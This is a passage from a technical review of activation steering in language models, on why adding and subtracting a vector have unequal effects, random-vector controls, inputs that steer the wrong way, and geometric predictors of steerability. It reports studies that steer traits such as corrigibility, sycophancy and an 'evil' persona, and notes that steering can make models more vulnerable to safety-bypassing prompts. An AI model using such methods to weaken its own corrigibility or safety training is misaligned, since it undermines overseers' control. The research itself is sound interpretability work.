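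The larger model is a better test because three of its baselines were near 50%, so those scores had about equal room to rise or fall. Addition still had at least twice the effect of subtraction. Corrigibility rose by 0.26 with addition and fell by 0.12 with subtraction, hallucination rose by 0.24 and fell by 0.12, and myopic reward rose by 0.17 and fell by 0.05. A floor or ceiling in the average can't explain these gaps, although an average near 50% may come from a lopsided mix of questions.

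A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can also move the baseline. Panickssery and colleagues used one to tell the larger model either to care only about immediate reward or to think about the long term. The last two columns show their results for the myopic-reward vector, converted to log-odds.

| System prompt | −1 | 0 | +1 | Log-odds change, −1 | Log-odds change, +1 |
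|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think long-term | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 | −0.08 | +0.36 |
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Want reward now | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 | −1.53 | +1.30 |

With the third prompt, the two signs had nearly equal effects, and both effects were much stronger. If steering added a constant to the log-odds, as in Bigelow and colleagues' account, all the numbers within each of the last two columns would be the same. They differ, so the prompt changed the model's sensitivity to the vector as well as its starting point. To control for the baseline, a researcher needs both log-odds for each question and a set of prompts on which the unsteered model is near 50%.

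#### Traits that have little room to rise

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, have made it possible to look at baselines across many traits. Their automated pipeline starts from a written description of a trait, generates replies that contrast on it, and filters them. Researchers have come to treat the resulting vectors as sliders for character traits such as sycophancy.

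Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined how well the slider image fits. They built persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and applied them with coefficients from 0 to 2.5. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They sorted the traits by the baseline score and the average gain at the largest coefficient:

- natural, if the baseline was at least 70 and the gain at most 10
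- steerable, if the baseline was below 70 and the gain at least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer
- intractable, if the baseline was below 70 and the gain at most 10, or if the recipe gave no usable vector

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and 5, excluding "evil" because the model refused to write positive examples of it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains were in traits the models rarely showed, and hyperbole gained the most in both.

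Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's trained defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. This is hard to distinguish from a ceiling effect, because a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points and so counts as natural however strong its vector is. The baseline alone predicted the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Negative coefficients would have been more informative for the natural traits, which have plenty of room to fall, but the audit used only positive ones.

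The "evil" result shows that a model can have a direction even when researchers fail to extract a vector for it from that model. Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil peaked at 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so some replies changed drastically and others hardly at all.

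#### Whether subtraction improved on fine-tuning

A low baseline also complicated an early dispute about sycophancy. When the first results circulated, critics argued that fine-tuning against sycophancy already removed it and that subtracting the steering vector added nothing. This fine-tuning trained the model's weights further on the same multiple-choice questions that produced the vector. The researchers replied that both methods had brought sycophancy in free text to about zero, so there was nothing left to remove.

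Panickssery and colleagues' published results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less tidy than either position:

| Method | Answer letters (0 to 1) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Subtraction | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning against sycophancy changed the model's choice of answer letters, the format used in training, far more than subtraction did, but it had no effect on free text. Subtraction lowered the free-text score by a third of a point on a ten-point scale, which is a small difference for 50 questions. The fine-tuned models were also a weak comparison, because training one towards sycophantic answers lowered its free-text sycophancy to zero and the researchers had not optimised the training settings.

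Corrigibility scores had more room to fall, with a free-text baseline of 2.82. Fine-tuning against corrigibility lowered the score to 1.60, subtraction lowered it to 2.30, and the two together lowered it to 0.96. Subtraction can therefore add to the effect of fine-tuning for some behaviours, but the sycophancy scores were too close to the floor to settle the dispute.

### General disruption that looks like suppression

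A large enough change to a model's activations, in any direction, can damage the computation behind a preference. If the model strongly favours the flattering answer, this damage tends to weaken that preference. Someone who tested only subtraction would count this as reduced flattery.

Measuring both signs makes it possible to separate the two kinds of effect. Let Δ₊ be the change in log-odds from adding the vector, and Δ₋ the change from subtracting it. Then

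signed part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

shared part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

Steering's effect has one part that reverses with the sign of the coefficient and another, caused by disruption to the model, that is the same for both signs. Suppose adding the vector raises flattery by 1 and subtracting it lowers flattery by 1, while the disruption lowers it by 0.8 in both cases. The measured changes are then +0.2 for addition and −1.8 for subtraction. Subtraction appears to work nine times as well, although the part that reverses is the same size in both directions.

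In Panickssery and colleagues' smaller model, subtracting the myopic-reward vector changed the log-odds of the myopic answer by −1.50, and adding it changed them by −0.10. The signed part of the effect, which reverses with the vector's sign, is 0.70, and the shared part, which does not, is −0.80. Disruption could explain the shared part, because the baseline favoured the myopic answer and disruption would push the model towards indifference. This explanation fits less well for corrigibility in the larger model, where subtraction changed the log-odds by −0.48 and addition by +1.30. The shared part is +0.41, which is away from indifference, so something else must have made the effect of addition larger.

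#### Random vectors as a control

Steering with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much adding any vector of that length changes the behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a study of sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The study used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. It asked each question with the answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the letter A. The sycophancy score was the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, so 0 means the model favours neither. Without steering, the score was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen.

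The researchers compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with ready-made role vectors, which Lu and colleagues had published in 2026 as part of their work on the "Assistant axis". Each role vector is the model's average activation while playing that role minus its average activation as the default assistant. Three of the roles were critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). They scaled every vector to length one, chose the coefficients on one half of the questions, and tested on the other half.

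| Vector | Gemma coefficient | Change in score | Qwen coefficient | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −2000 | −0.88 | −200 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | 2000 | −0.71 | 200 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | 2000 | −0.52 | 200 | −2.27 |
| Judge | 2000 | −0.56 | 200 | −1.70 |
| Peacekeeper | 2000 | −0.05 | −200 | −0.71 |
| Pacifist | 2000 | +0.10 | 500 | incoherent text |
| Collaborator | 500 | +0.05 | −100 | −0.03 |
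| Random, mean of ten | 2000 | −0.15 | 200 | −0.76 |
| Random, mean of ten | −2000 | −0.22 | −200 | −1.10 |

On Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and subtracting the sycophancy vector had about four times as much. On Qwen, random vectors at the same coefficient lowered the score by 1.10, more than half the sycophancy vector's effect. Their effects also varied so much that the sycophancy vector's effect was only about one standard deviation beyond their mean. A random vector is as likely to point away from honesty as towards it, so a fall in the average score whether the vectors are added or subtracted is evidence of disruption. Without this control, the Qwen result would have looked like stronger evidence of steering than the Gemma result.

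Steering against sycophancy could also make a model contradict everything. Kelkar and colleagues tested this in Qwen with eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, or with the sycophancy vector subtracted, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. The Devil's Advocate vector left three cases unclear. The sample was small, and the AI system that graded the replies was not blinded to which vector had produced each one.

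#### Opposite roles are not opposite vectors

The conformist roles did not produce the rise in sycophancy that their names suggest. On Gemma, their average effect was +0.03, compared with −0.60 for the critical roles. Kelkar and colleagues treat Gemma as the fairer test because Qwen already agreed with the user 84% of the time. That left little room for Qwen's agreement rate to rise, but the log-probability score has no upper limit, so the high starting rate cannot fully explain why Qwen's score did not rise. On Qwen, the tuning procedure also chose negative coefficients for Peacekeeper and Collaborator, which steered the model away from those roles, so their results do not directly test whether steering toward them raises sycophancy.

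The comparison also differs from reversing a sign because the Peacekeeper vector is not the negative of the Judge vector. On Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.65, so they pointed in broadly the same direction, probably because every role vector includes a step away from the default assistant. As an invented example, suppose the first number of an activation measures distance from the default and the second measures criticism. If Judge is (2, 1) and Peacekeeper is (2, −1), their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting Judge adds (−2, −1) to the activation, which reduces criticism but also moves the first number in the opposite direction from Peacekeeper.

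The Assistant axis combines 275 of these contrasts between a role and the default assistant. One end represents the default assistant, and the other an average of many characters rather than a single opposite. Steering along the axis at the chosen coefficients lowered the sycophancy score by 0.38 on Gemma and 2.41 on Qwen. These figures cover only one sign, so they don't show whether steering the other way would make the models more sycophantic.

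A role vector can need opposite signs in different models to have the same effect. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them reduced it. Some vectors do have sizeable effects in both directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering could make models considerably more or less vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safety training, depending on the behaviour.

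### Suppressing an answer without replacing it

Subtraction can also suppress a concept without producing its opposite, because lowering one word's probability doesn't favour any particular replacement. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and "Sacramento" 0.02. Lowering the logit of "Austin" by 3 reduces its probability to 0.07. The freed probability is shared among all the other words in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "Sacramento" rises only to about 0.05. Raising "Sacramento" to 0.50 would also require adding 3 to its own logit.

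Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured the difference in Gemma-2-2B. They used a transcoder, which approximates the model's feed-forward networks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they grouped the features that seemed to represent Dallas, Texas or Austin. They then tried to swap in another state's answer by pushing down the original features with a multiplier of −2 and pushing up the other state's features with a multiplier of 20. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched in number and distribution across layers.

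The table gives the share of attempts that removed the original answer and the share that produced the intended new one.

| Subject | Targeted: removed | Targeted: replaced | Random: removed | Random: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

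Random features removed the original answer more often than targeted ones in three of the four subjects, but almost never produced the intended replacement. Judged by removal alone, the random intervention would look like the better method. When Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of features and strength for each pair, the targeted replacement rate rose to between 18.9% and 77.8%. When they searched over strengths for the random features, the replacement rate was at most 7.6%.

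Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing an answer only requires disturbing enough of the features behind it, while replacing it requires features that carry the specific new answer. That is plausible, but their control does not isolate the negative push, because the random intervention also amplified unrelated features, which may have displaced the answer by itself. The experiment also changed dozens of features at once rather than reversing one steering vector. It supports the general point that making an answer disappear is weak evidence of control, but it does not estimate how often subtracting a steering vector fails to produce the opposite concept.

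Tests with two answer letters cannot show whether subtracting a direction suppresses a behaviour or replaces it with its opposite. Suppose that 50% of a model's free replies are flattering, 10% are critical and 40% are neither, and that subtraction changes these shares to 5%, 15% and 80%. If only flattering and critical replies are counted, the flattering share falls from 83% to 25%, which looks like a reversal even though most replies are now neutral. Researchers therefore need to score the opposite concept separately and allow for replies that show neither. They also need to compare the results with those from random vectors, because disrupting the model can also produce neutral text.

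### The dose needed and the largest effect

Even with these controls, comparing the signs at one coefficient can give the wrong answer about which is stronger. One sign may need a larger coefficient but eventually have a greater effect. Pharmacologists call the first property potency and the second efficacy. A simple response curve contains both:

E(α) = E_max · |α| / (m + |α|)

E is the size of the change from the baseline, E_max is the largest change that steering with a given sign can produce, and m is the coefficient that produces half of E_max. Suppose addition has an E_max of 80 points and an m of 4, and subtraction has an E_max of 40 points and an m of 1.

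| Size of coefficient | Effect of addition | Effect of subtraction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 60 | 36.9 | 1.63 |

A researcher who tests a coefficient of 1 finds that subtraction is stronger, and one who tests 4 finds the opposite.

Comparing slopes doesn't solve the problem. Near zero, the slope of each curve is E_max / m, so the ratio of the two slopes is

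(E_max₊ / E_max₋) · (m₋ / m₊)

The ratio of the slopes can't determine both factors. If subtraction had an m of 2 instead of 1, both slopes would be 20 and their ratio would be 1, the same as for two identical curves, even though addition could still achieve twice as much.

Papers often use an even coarser summary called steerability, which is the slope of a single straight line fitted to the response curve across both signs. Changes of −3 and +1 at coefficients of −1 and 1 give a slope of 2. Changes of −2 and +2 give the same slope, so steerability does not show whether the response is symmetric.

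Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, showed the problem in a different comparison, between ordinary chat and agents (models that work through a task with tools). Earlier work had divided the effect of steering in an agent by its effect in chat. Pinto measured response curves in both settings for several models and found that this ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others in all five cases he could score. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height in both settings, but the halfway point was at a coefficient of 5.9 in the agent and 4.8 in chat. A low ratio at a small coefficient therefore mostly reflected the agent's need for a larger coefficient. The same algebra applies to the two signs of one vector, though Pinto did not compare them.

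A better comparison fits a curve to each sign and reports the halfway coefficient and the largest effect for both. The fit has to exclude coefficients at which the text breaks down. In one of Pinto's cases, with OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the text had broken down. The fitted curve put the halfway coefficient at 37, higher than in chat, although the response had first passed 50% at a lower coefficient than in chat.

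### Training one vector for both signs

A difference of means is calculated from activations without testing what either sign does to the output. Bi-directional preference optimisation, a method from 2024, instead trains the vector so that adding it favours one kind of reply and subtracting it favours the other. Each training question has two replies, y₊ showing the behaviour and y₋ showing its opposite. Let r(u) be the change in log(p(y₊) / p(y₋)) when the shift u is added to the activations. One can write the goal as minimising

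L(v) = −log σ(β · r(v)) − log σ(−β · r(−v))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a positive setting. The first term is small when adding v favours y₊, and the second is small when subtracting v favours y₋.

This objective also favours equal effects in both directions. In the earlier example, addition changed the log-odds by +0.2 and subtraction by −1.8. With β = 1, the two loss terms are 0.60 and 0.15, which total 0.75. Changes of +1 and −1 have the same signed part but a total loss of only 0.63, because weakening one direction raises the loss more than strengthening the other by the same amount lowers it.

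For small shifts, one can see what training is able to correct by expanding r around zero:

r(v) ≈ g · v + ½ vᵀHv

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Reversing v reverses the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the second term is the part of the effect shared by both signs. Averaging activations does nothing to keep this term small, whereas training can favour a vector with a large g · v and a small vᵀHv. This could correct an imbalance caused by how later layers respond to the shift. The correction applies to the questions and coefficients used in training and may not carry over to a different prompt, which has its own g and H.

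Training for both signs doesn't remove a floor or ceiling. It also doesn't guarantee that subtracting the direction replaces the behaviour with its opposite, because r depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two replies. Suppose both replies start with a probability of 0.02, and subtraction lowers y₊ to 0.001 and y₋ to 0.01. The ratio of y₊ to y₋ falls by a factor of 10, as intended, so the loss falls. But the opposite reply, y₋, is now half as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to other text.

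Zeng and colleagues cite a later extension of the preference-based approach by Jaewook Lee and colleagues (2026), who used preference optimisation to learn vectors for tutors' styles from recorded dialogue. Such training may reduce the asymmetry between the two signs, but a low loss on pairs of prepared replies isn't enough to show it. Showing it would require testing both signs on free text generated from new prompts, and comparing them against an ordinary difference of means and random vectors of the same length.

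## Why the same shift moves some inputs the wrong way

Premise 5 is that two-way steering works on each input, not only on average. Most of the results so far are averages, so a vector could raise flattery on most questions, lower it on the rest, and still appear to work. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that such reversals are common.

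### One slope for each question

Tan and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most from a collection that a language model wrote to test traits and opinions, such as interest in science. They built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which are now several generations old.

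A test question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logit difference between its two answers, measured at seven steering coefficients (−1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5). A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In a dataset about accepting a new goal that is no more dangerous than the old one, most slopes clustered around a high median. In the myopic-reward dataset, the slopes formed two clusters. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

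When Tan and colleagues searched the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results. The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' average slopes. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the particular model.

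### What the average hides

Suppose 60% of inputs have a slope of +1 and 40% have a slope of −0.5. The mean slope is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.4, the same as if every input had a slope of +0.4. Adding the steering vector with a coefficient of −1 lowers the logit difference by 1 on 60% of inputs and raises it by 0.5 on the other 40%. If this were a sycophancy vector, using it to reduce flattery would make the flattering answer more likely on 40% of questions.

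The share of anti-steerable inputs can be misleading too, because it counts every negative slope, however small. For example, a fall in the logit difference from 5 to 4.9 lowers the probability of the positive answer only from 99.33% to 99.26%. If a vector's effects scatter evenly around zero, 50% of inputs will be anti-steerable, so a share close to half may mean that the vector has no consistent effect, rather than that it strongly moves half the inputs the wrong way. The sizes of the slopes are needed to distinguish these cases.

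Steerability also hides differences between the two signs, as the previous section showed. With Tan and colleagues' coefficients, the least-squares slope is

slope = Σ α · m(α) / 7

where m(α) is the logit difference at coefficient α, and 7 is the sum of the squared coefficients. Any change that is the same for α and −α cancels out of this sum. If the response is a straight line on each side of zero, the fitted slope is the average of the slopes on the two sides. Very different responses can therefore have the same steerability:

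| Response | Change at −1 | Change at +1 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs work | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Only addition works | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Only subtraction works | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition works, subtraction backfires | +2 | +1 | −0.5 |

The last input counts as anti-steerable even though adding the vector has the intended effect. For two-way steering, it is more informative to report how many inputs move the right way when the vector is added, when it is subtracted, and in both cases.

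### Answer letters and the word "Yes"

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors for the least reliable datasets encoded something other than the behaviour, and the answer format was an obvious candidate. They had randomised whether A or B was the positive answer. For questions about traits, which ask whether the model would say a given statement, they had also balanced whether the positive answer was "Yes" or "No", but the effect of steering still depended on the format.

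Tan and colleagues found that the slope differed depending on which letter was the positive answer, which they call steerability bias. This is different from an ordinary preference for A, which raises the logit difference whenever A is the positive answer but can leave the slope the same for both letters. The dataset about accepting a new goal was easier to steer when B was the positive answer, while one about whether the model knows it is a language model was easier with A. Neither letter was easier in general, but steering towards "Yes" tended to work better than steering towards "No".

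Suppose the average slope is 0.3, and the format adds 0.8 when the positive answer is "Yes" and subtracts 0.8 when it is "No". The slopes are then 1.1 and −0.5, so half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the data are balanced and the average slope is positive.

In a toy model of how this can happen, the first number of an activation is the model's leaning towards "Yes", and the second is +1 if "Yes" expresses the trait and −1 if "No" does. Later layers multiply the two numbers to get the advantage of the answer that expresses the trait. Adding 1 to the first number therefore raises this advantage by 1 when "Yes" expresses the trait and lowers it by 1 when "No" does.

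Balanced data should keep such a push towards "Yes" out of the vector, but the cancellation may be incomplete. If the answer word contributes +3 to the difference when "Yes" is positive and −2 when "No" is positive, the average over equal numbers of both cases is still +0.5. Balancing the data again can't remove this remainder. Correcting the model's baseline preference doesn't help either, because it shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every coefficient, which doesn't change the slope.

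The answer format explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of the variation remained unexplained in many others. All the tests were multiple choice, so they don't show how often steering would move free text the wrong way.

### Vectors under a different prompt

Changing the instructions can also alter how well a vector works. Tan and colleagues built some vectors from ordinary questions and applied them after the user had told the model to have or lack the trait. They built others under a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied them when the user discouraged it, or the reverse.

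Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually stayed easy to steer under the new one. The rank correlation between the slopes under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The slopes were lower on average under the new prompt, particularly for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although the rank correlations between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer were only −0.26 and −0.46. Even this weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often use steering to get behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

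### Agreement among the examples

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs, in the activations used to build a steering vector, that it would be unreliable. They tested 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

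Braun and colleagues use a different definition of anti-steerable from the earlier one. They count an input as anti-steerable if the logit difference falls at a coefficient of 1, so the shares they report describe only addition. The last input in the table above would pass their test.

One predictor is how closely the individual pairs agree on a direction. If dᵢ is the positive activation minus the negative one for pair i, and v is the mean of these differences, then

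agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

If every difference has the same length L, this simplifies to ‖v‖ / L, the fraction of the length that remains after averaging. For the two changes in the earlier example, (1, 4) and (1, −4), the agreement is 0.24.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset were all the same length, those ratios would mean agreements of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Datasets with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. The thesis treats answer-format bias as one case of this disagreement, since pairs with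 "Yes" as the positive answer may point in a different direction from pairs with "No".

The link between agreement among the pairs and effect size may partly reflect vector length. A coefficient of 1 adds the vector at its natural length, and the vector is shorter when the pairs disagree, so its effect is weaker. Doubling the coefficient would compensate for a vector of half the length. But lengthening the vector doesn't reverse the sign of a small linear effect, so length alone can't explain why low agreement also goes with more anti-steerable inputs. The share of anti-steerable inputs is therefore stronger evidence than effect size.

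There is also reason to doubt that raising the agreement would make steering more reliable. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The thesis found that these additions increased agreement, and with some of them, ten pairs were enough to give a stable vector. Yet no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others, and 29% to 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way.

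A likely explanation is that every positive prompt contains the same instruction and every negative prompt contains its opposite. This adds a similar difference to each pair, which raises the cosine whether or not that difference controls the answer. All the tests used the plain question format, which may have favoured vectors built from it. Still, agreement seems more useful for comparing behaviours under one recipe than for choosing between recipes.

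### Separation along the steering direction

The other predictor in Braun and colleagues' study is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. They measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |p₊ − p₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the mean projections of the two groups, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. With means of +2 and −2 and standard deviations of 1, d′ is 4. If the standard deviations were 4, d′ would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily. Higher d′ was associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and the rank correlations were again significant.

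When the groups overlapped along the steering direction, a trained linear classifier could often find another direction that separated them almost completely. In those cases, the model's activations contain the distinction, but the difference of means captures it poorly.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on newer models and a wider range of material. They used 26 datasets on traits and opinions, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

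SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the variances of the positive and negative activations, each summed over all components. Unlike d′, this ratio counts variation in every direction. The table shows how the ratio and agreement each correlate with the average slope. Each combination of dataset and layer is one observation.

| Model | SNR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
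| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Across all the models, the correlation for SNR was still 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. With ranks instead of raw values, controlling for the dataset lowered it to 0.56.

One reason for such a link is sampling error. If a researcher estimates the vector from n independent positives and n independent negatives, the expected squared length of the error is (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋) / n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is nearly at right angles to the true mean difference, so the squared cosine between the estimate and the true difference is roughly

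n · SNR / (1 + n · SNR)

With 250 examples of each kind and an SNR of 0.02, the cosine is about 0.91. With an SNR of 0.002, it falls to about 0.58, and much of the vector is noise.

Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this idea on artificial activations whose true concept direction they knew. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between SNR and the cosine similarity of the estimated and true directions was 0.91. But in these data, only the concept differed systematically between the two groups. Real positive and negative examples can also differ in length, wording or answer format. Such a difference can raise the SNR and give a very precise estimate of the wrong direction.

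The results on real models are for the average slope, not the share of inputs that move the wrong way. A vector with a slope of +1 on some inputs and −0.5 on others could therefore score as well as one with a slope of 0.4 on every input. Most of the evidence that geometry predicts reliability for individual inputs comes from Braun's work on one 2023 model.

### Why a study of 50 behaviours found no link

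Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, concluded the opposite, that the separation between positive and negative examples has negligible value for predicting whether steering succeeds. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, harmful behaviours, writing styles, occupations and public figures. Across these targets, the correlation between separation and the average trait score that GPT-4.1 gave the steered replies was −0.045, or −0.122 using ranks, and neither was statistically significant.

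The small number of targets can't explain the disagreement. With 50 points, a correlation of −0.045 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24, far below the 0.63 to 0.82 in the table above. The choice of model probably doesn't explain it either, because Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.69 between SNR and steerability in Llama 3.1 8B.

The definition of separation explains more. Bas and Novak describe it in one place as the mean difference between activations and in another as the difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If they used trait scores, the result is not evidence about the geometry of the activations. If they used the length of the activation difference, they didn't divide it by the spread within each group, as d′ and SNR do. A gap of 4 separates two groups well if their standard deviations are 1, but poorly if they are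 10.

In Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for the trait datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, the squared length of the vector, which leaves out this division, had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for SNR. But the squared length had a rank correlation of 0.49. Leaving out the division therefore makes the measure a worse predictor, but probably doesn't by itself eliminate the relationship.

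The measures of success also differ. Bas and Novak used the level of the trait in the steered replies, while the other studies used the change that steering caused. Suppose steering raises conscientiousness from 80 to 85 and deception from 5 to 60. Conscientiousness ends at the higher level, although steering had eleven times as much effect on deception. The average trait level may also include incoherent replies produced at strong coefficients. A judge's score for a Marie Curie impression depends on facts and style over many sentences, while a logit difference depends on a single token.

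The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Separation relative to spread predicts the average response on multiple-choice questions, while Bas and Novak's measure does not predict how strongly a trait appears in free text. One could test whether the geometric predictors work for free text by calculating d′ and SNR for the same 50 targets and comparing them with the change in trait score from baseline, separately for addition and subtraction.

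### Letting the direction depend on the input

If different inputs need different directions, one response is to stop using the same vector for all of them. The shift becomes

h → h + αv(h)

where v(h) is a rule that gives a direction for each activation. Mathematicians call such a rule a vector field. Jiaqian Li, Yanshu Li and Kuan-Hao Huang use the term in the title of their 2026 paper, *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*.

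Making the shift depend on the activation can help. Let s(h) be a score for how strongly the model favours the target behaviour at activation h, and let g(h) be the gradient of s, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A small fixed shift αv changes the score by about α g(h) · v, whose sign depends on the activation because g does. A shift of αg(h) changes the score by about α‖g(h)‖². For small coefficients, adding this shift therefore raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score for every input, unless the gradient is zero.

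In the invented "Yes" and "No" model, the score is the product of the activation's two numbers, so the gradient at (a, b) is (b, a). The table compares steering along the fixed vector (1, 0) with steering along the gradient, each with coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1.

| Activation | Fixed, +0.1 | Fixed, −0.1 | Gradient, +0.1 | Gradient, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), "Yes" expresses the trait | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
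| (0.5, −1), "No" expresses the trait | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.13 |

The fixed vector moves the second input the wrong way under both signs, while the gradient reliably moves both inputs as intended only when the steps are small. At a coefficient of −3, the gradient moves the first input's activation from (0.5, 1) to (−2.5, −0.5) and raises its score from 0.5 to 1.25, when it should have lowered it. Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time avoids this particular error.

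Following the gradient also changes the second number, which represents which answer expresses the trait, so the score rises partly because the model represents the question differently. In a real model, a score trained on a limited set of examples could have many such shortcuts, and following its gradient could exploit them.

There is some evidence that adapting steering to each input improves average results, including Dalili and colleagues' truthfulness scores. Bas and Novak cite another method that adjusts the steering strength for each input and improved results on truthfulness tasks. Adjusting only the strength can leave an input unsteered when it doesn't need steering, but it can't move an anti-steerable input the right way unless the strength can change sign. Average truthfulness can also rise while some answers become less truthful, so these methods should be tested the same way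 as fixed vectors, by measuring the change on each input under both addition and subtraction.

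## When a direction that detects a concept steers against it

Premise 6 is that a direction separating positive from negative examples also drives the behaviour, with the same sign. A direction detects a concept if positive examples have higher projections on it than negative ones. It controls the concept if moving activations along it changes what the model does. Reading activations is enough to measure detection, but measuring control requires an intervention.

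### Detection comes with the recipe

A difference of means always detects its concept on average. The average inner product with v is higher for the positive examples than for the negative ones by

μ₊ · v − μ₋ · v = (μ₊ − μ₋) · v = ‖v‖²

which can't be negative. Control has no such guarantee. The effect of a small shift on the behaviour score is proportional to g · v, and the score's gradient g depends on the later layers, which play no part in the averaging. If v = (2, 1) and g = (−1, 1), the positive examples score 5 higher on average, yet adding v lowers the behaviour score by about 1 per unit of the coefficient. Swapping the two poles doesn't help, because −v then detects the new positive concept and steers against that one instead.

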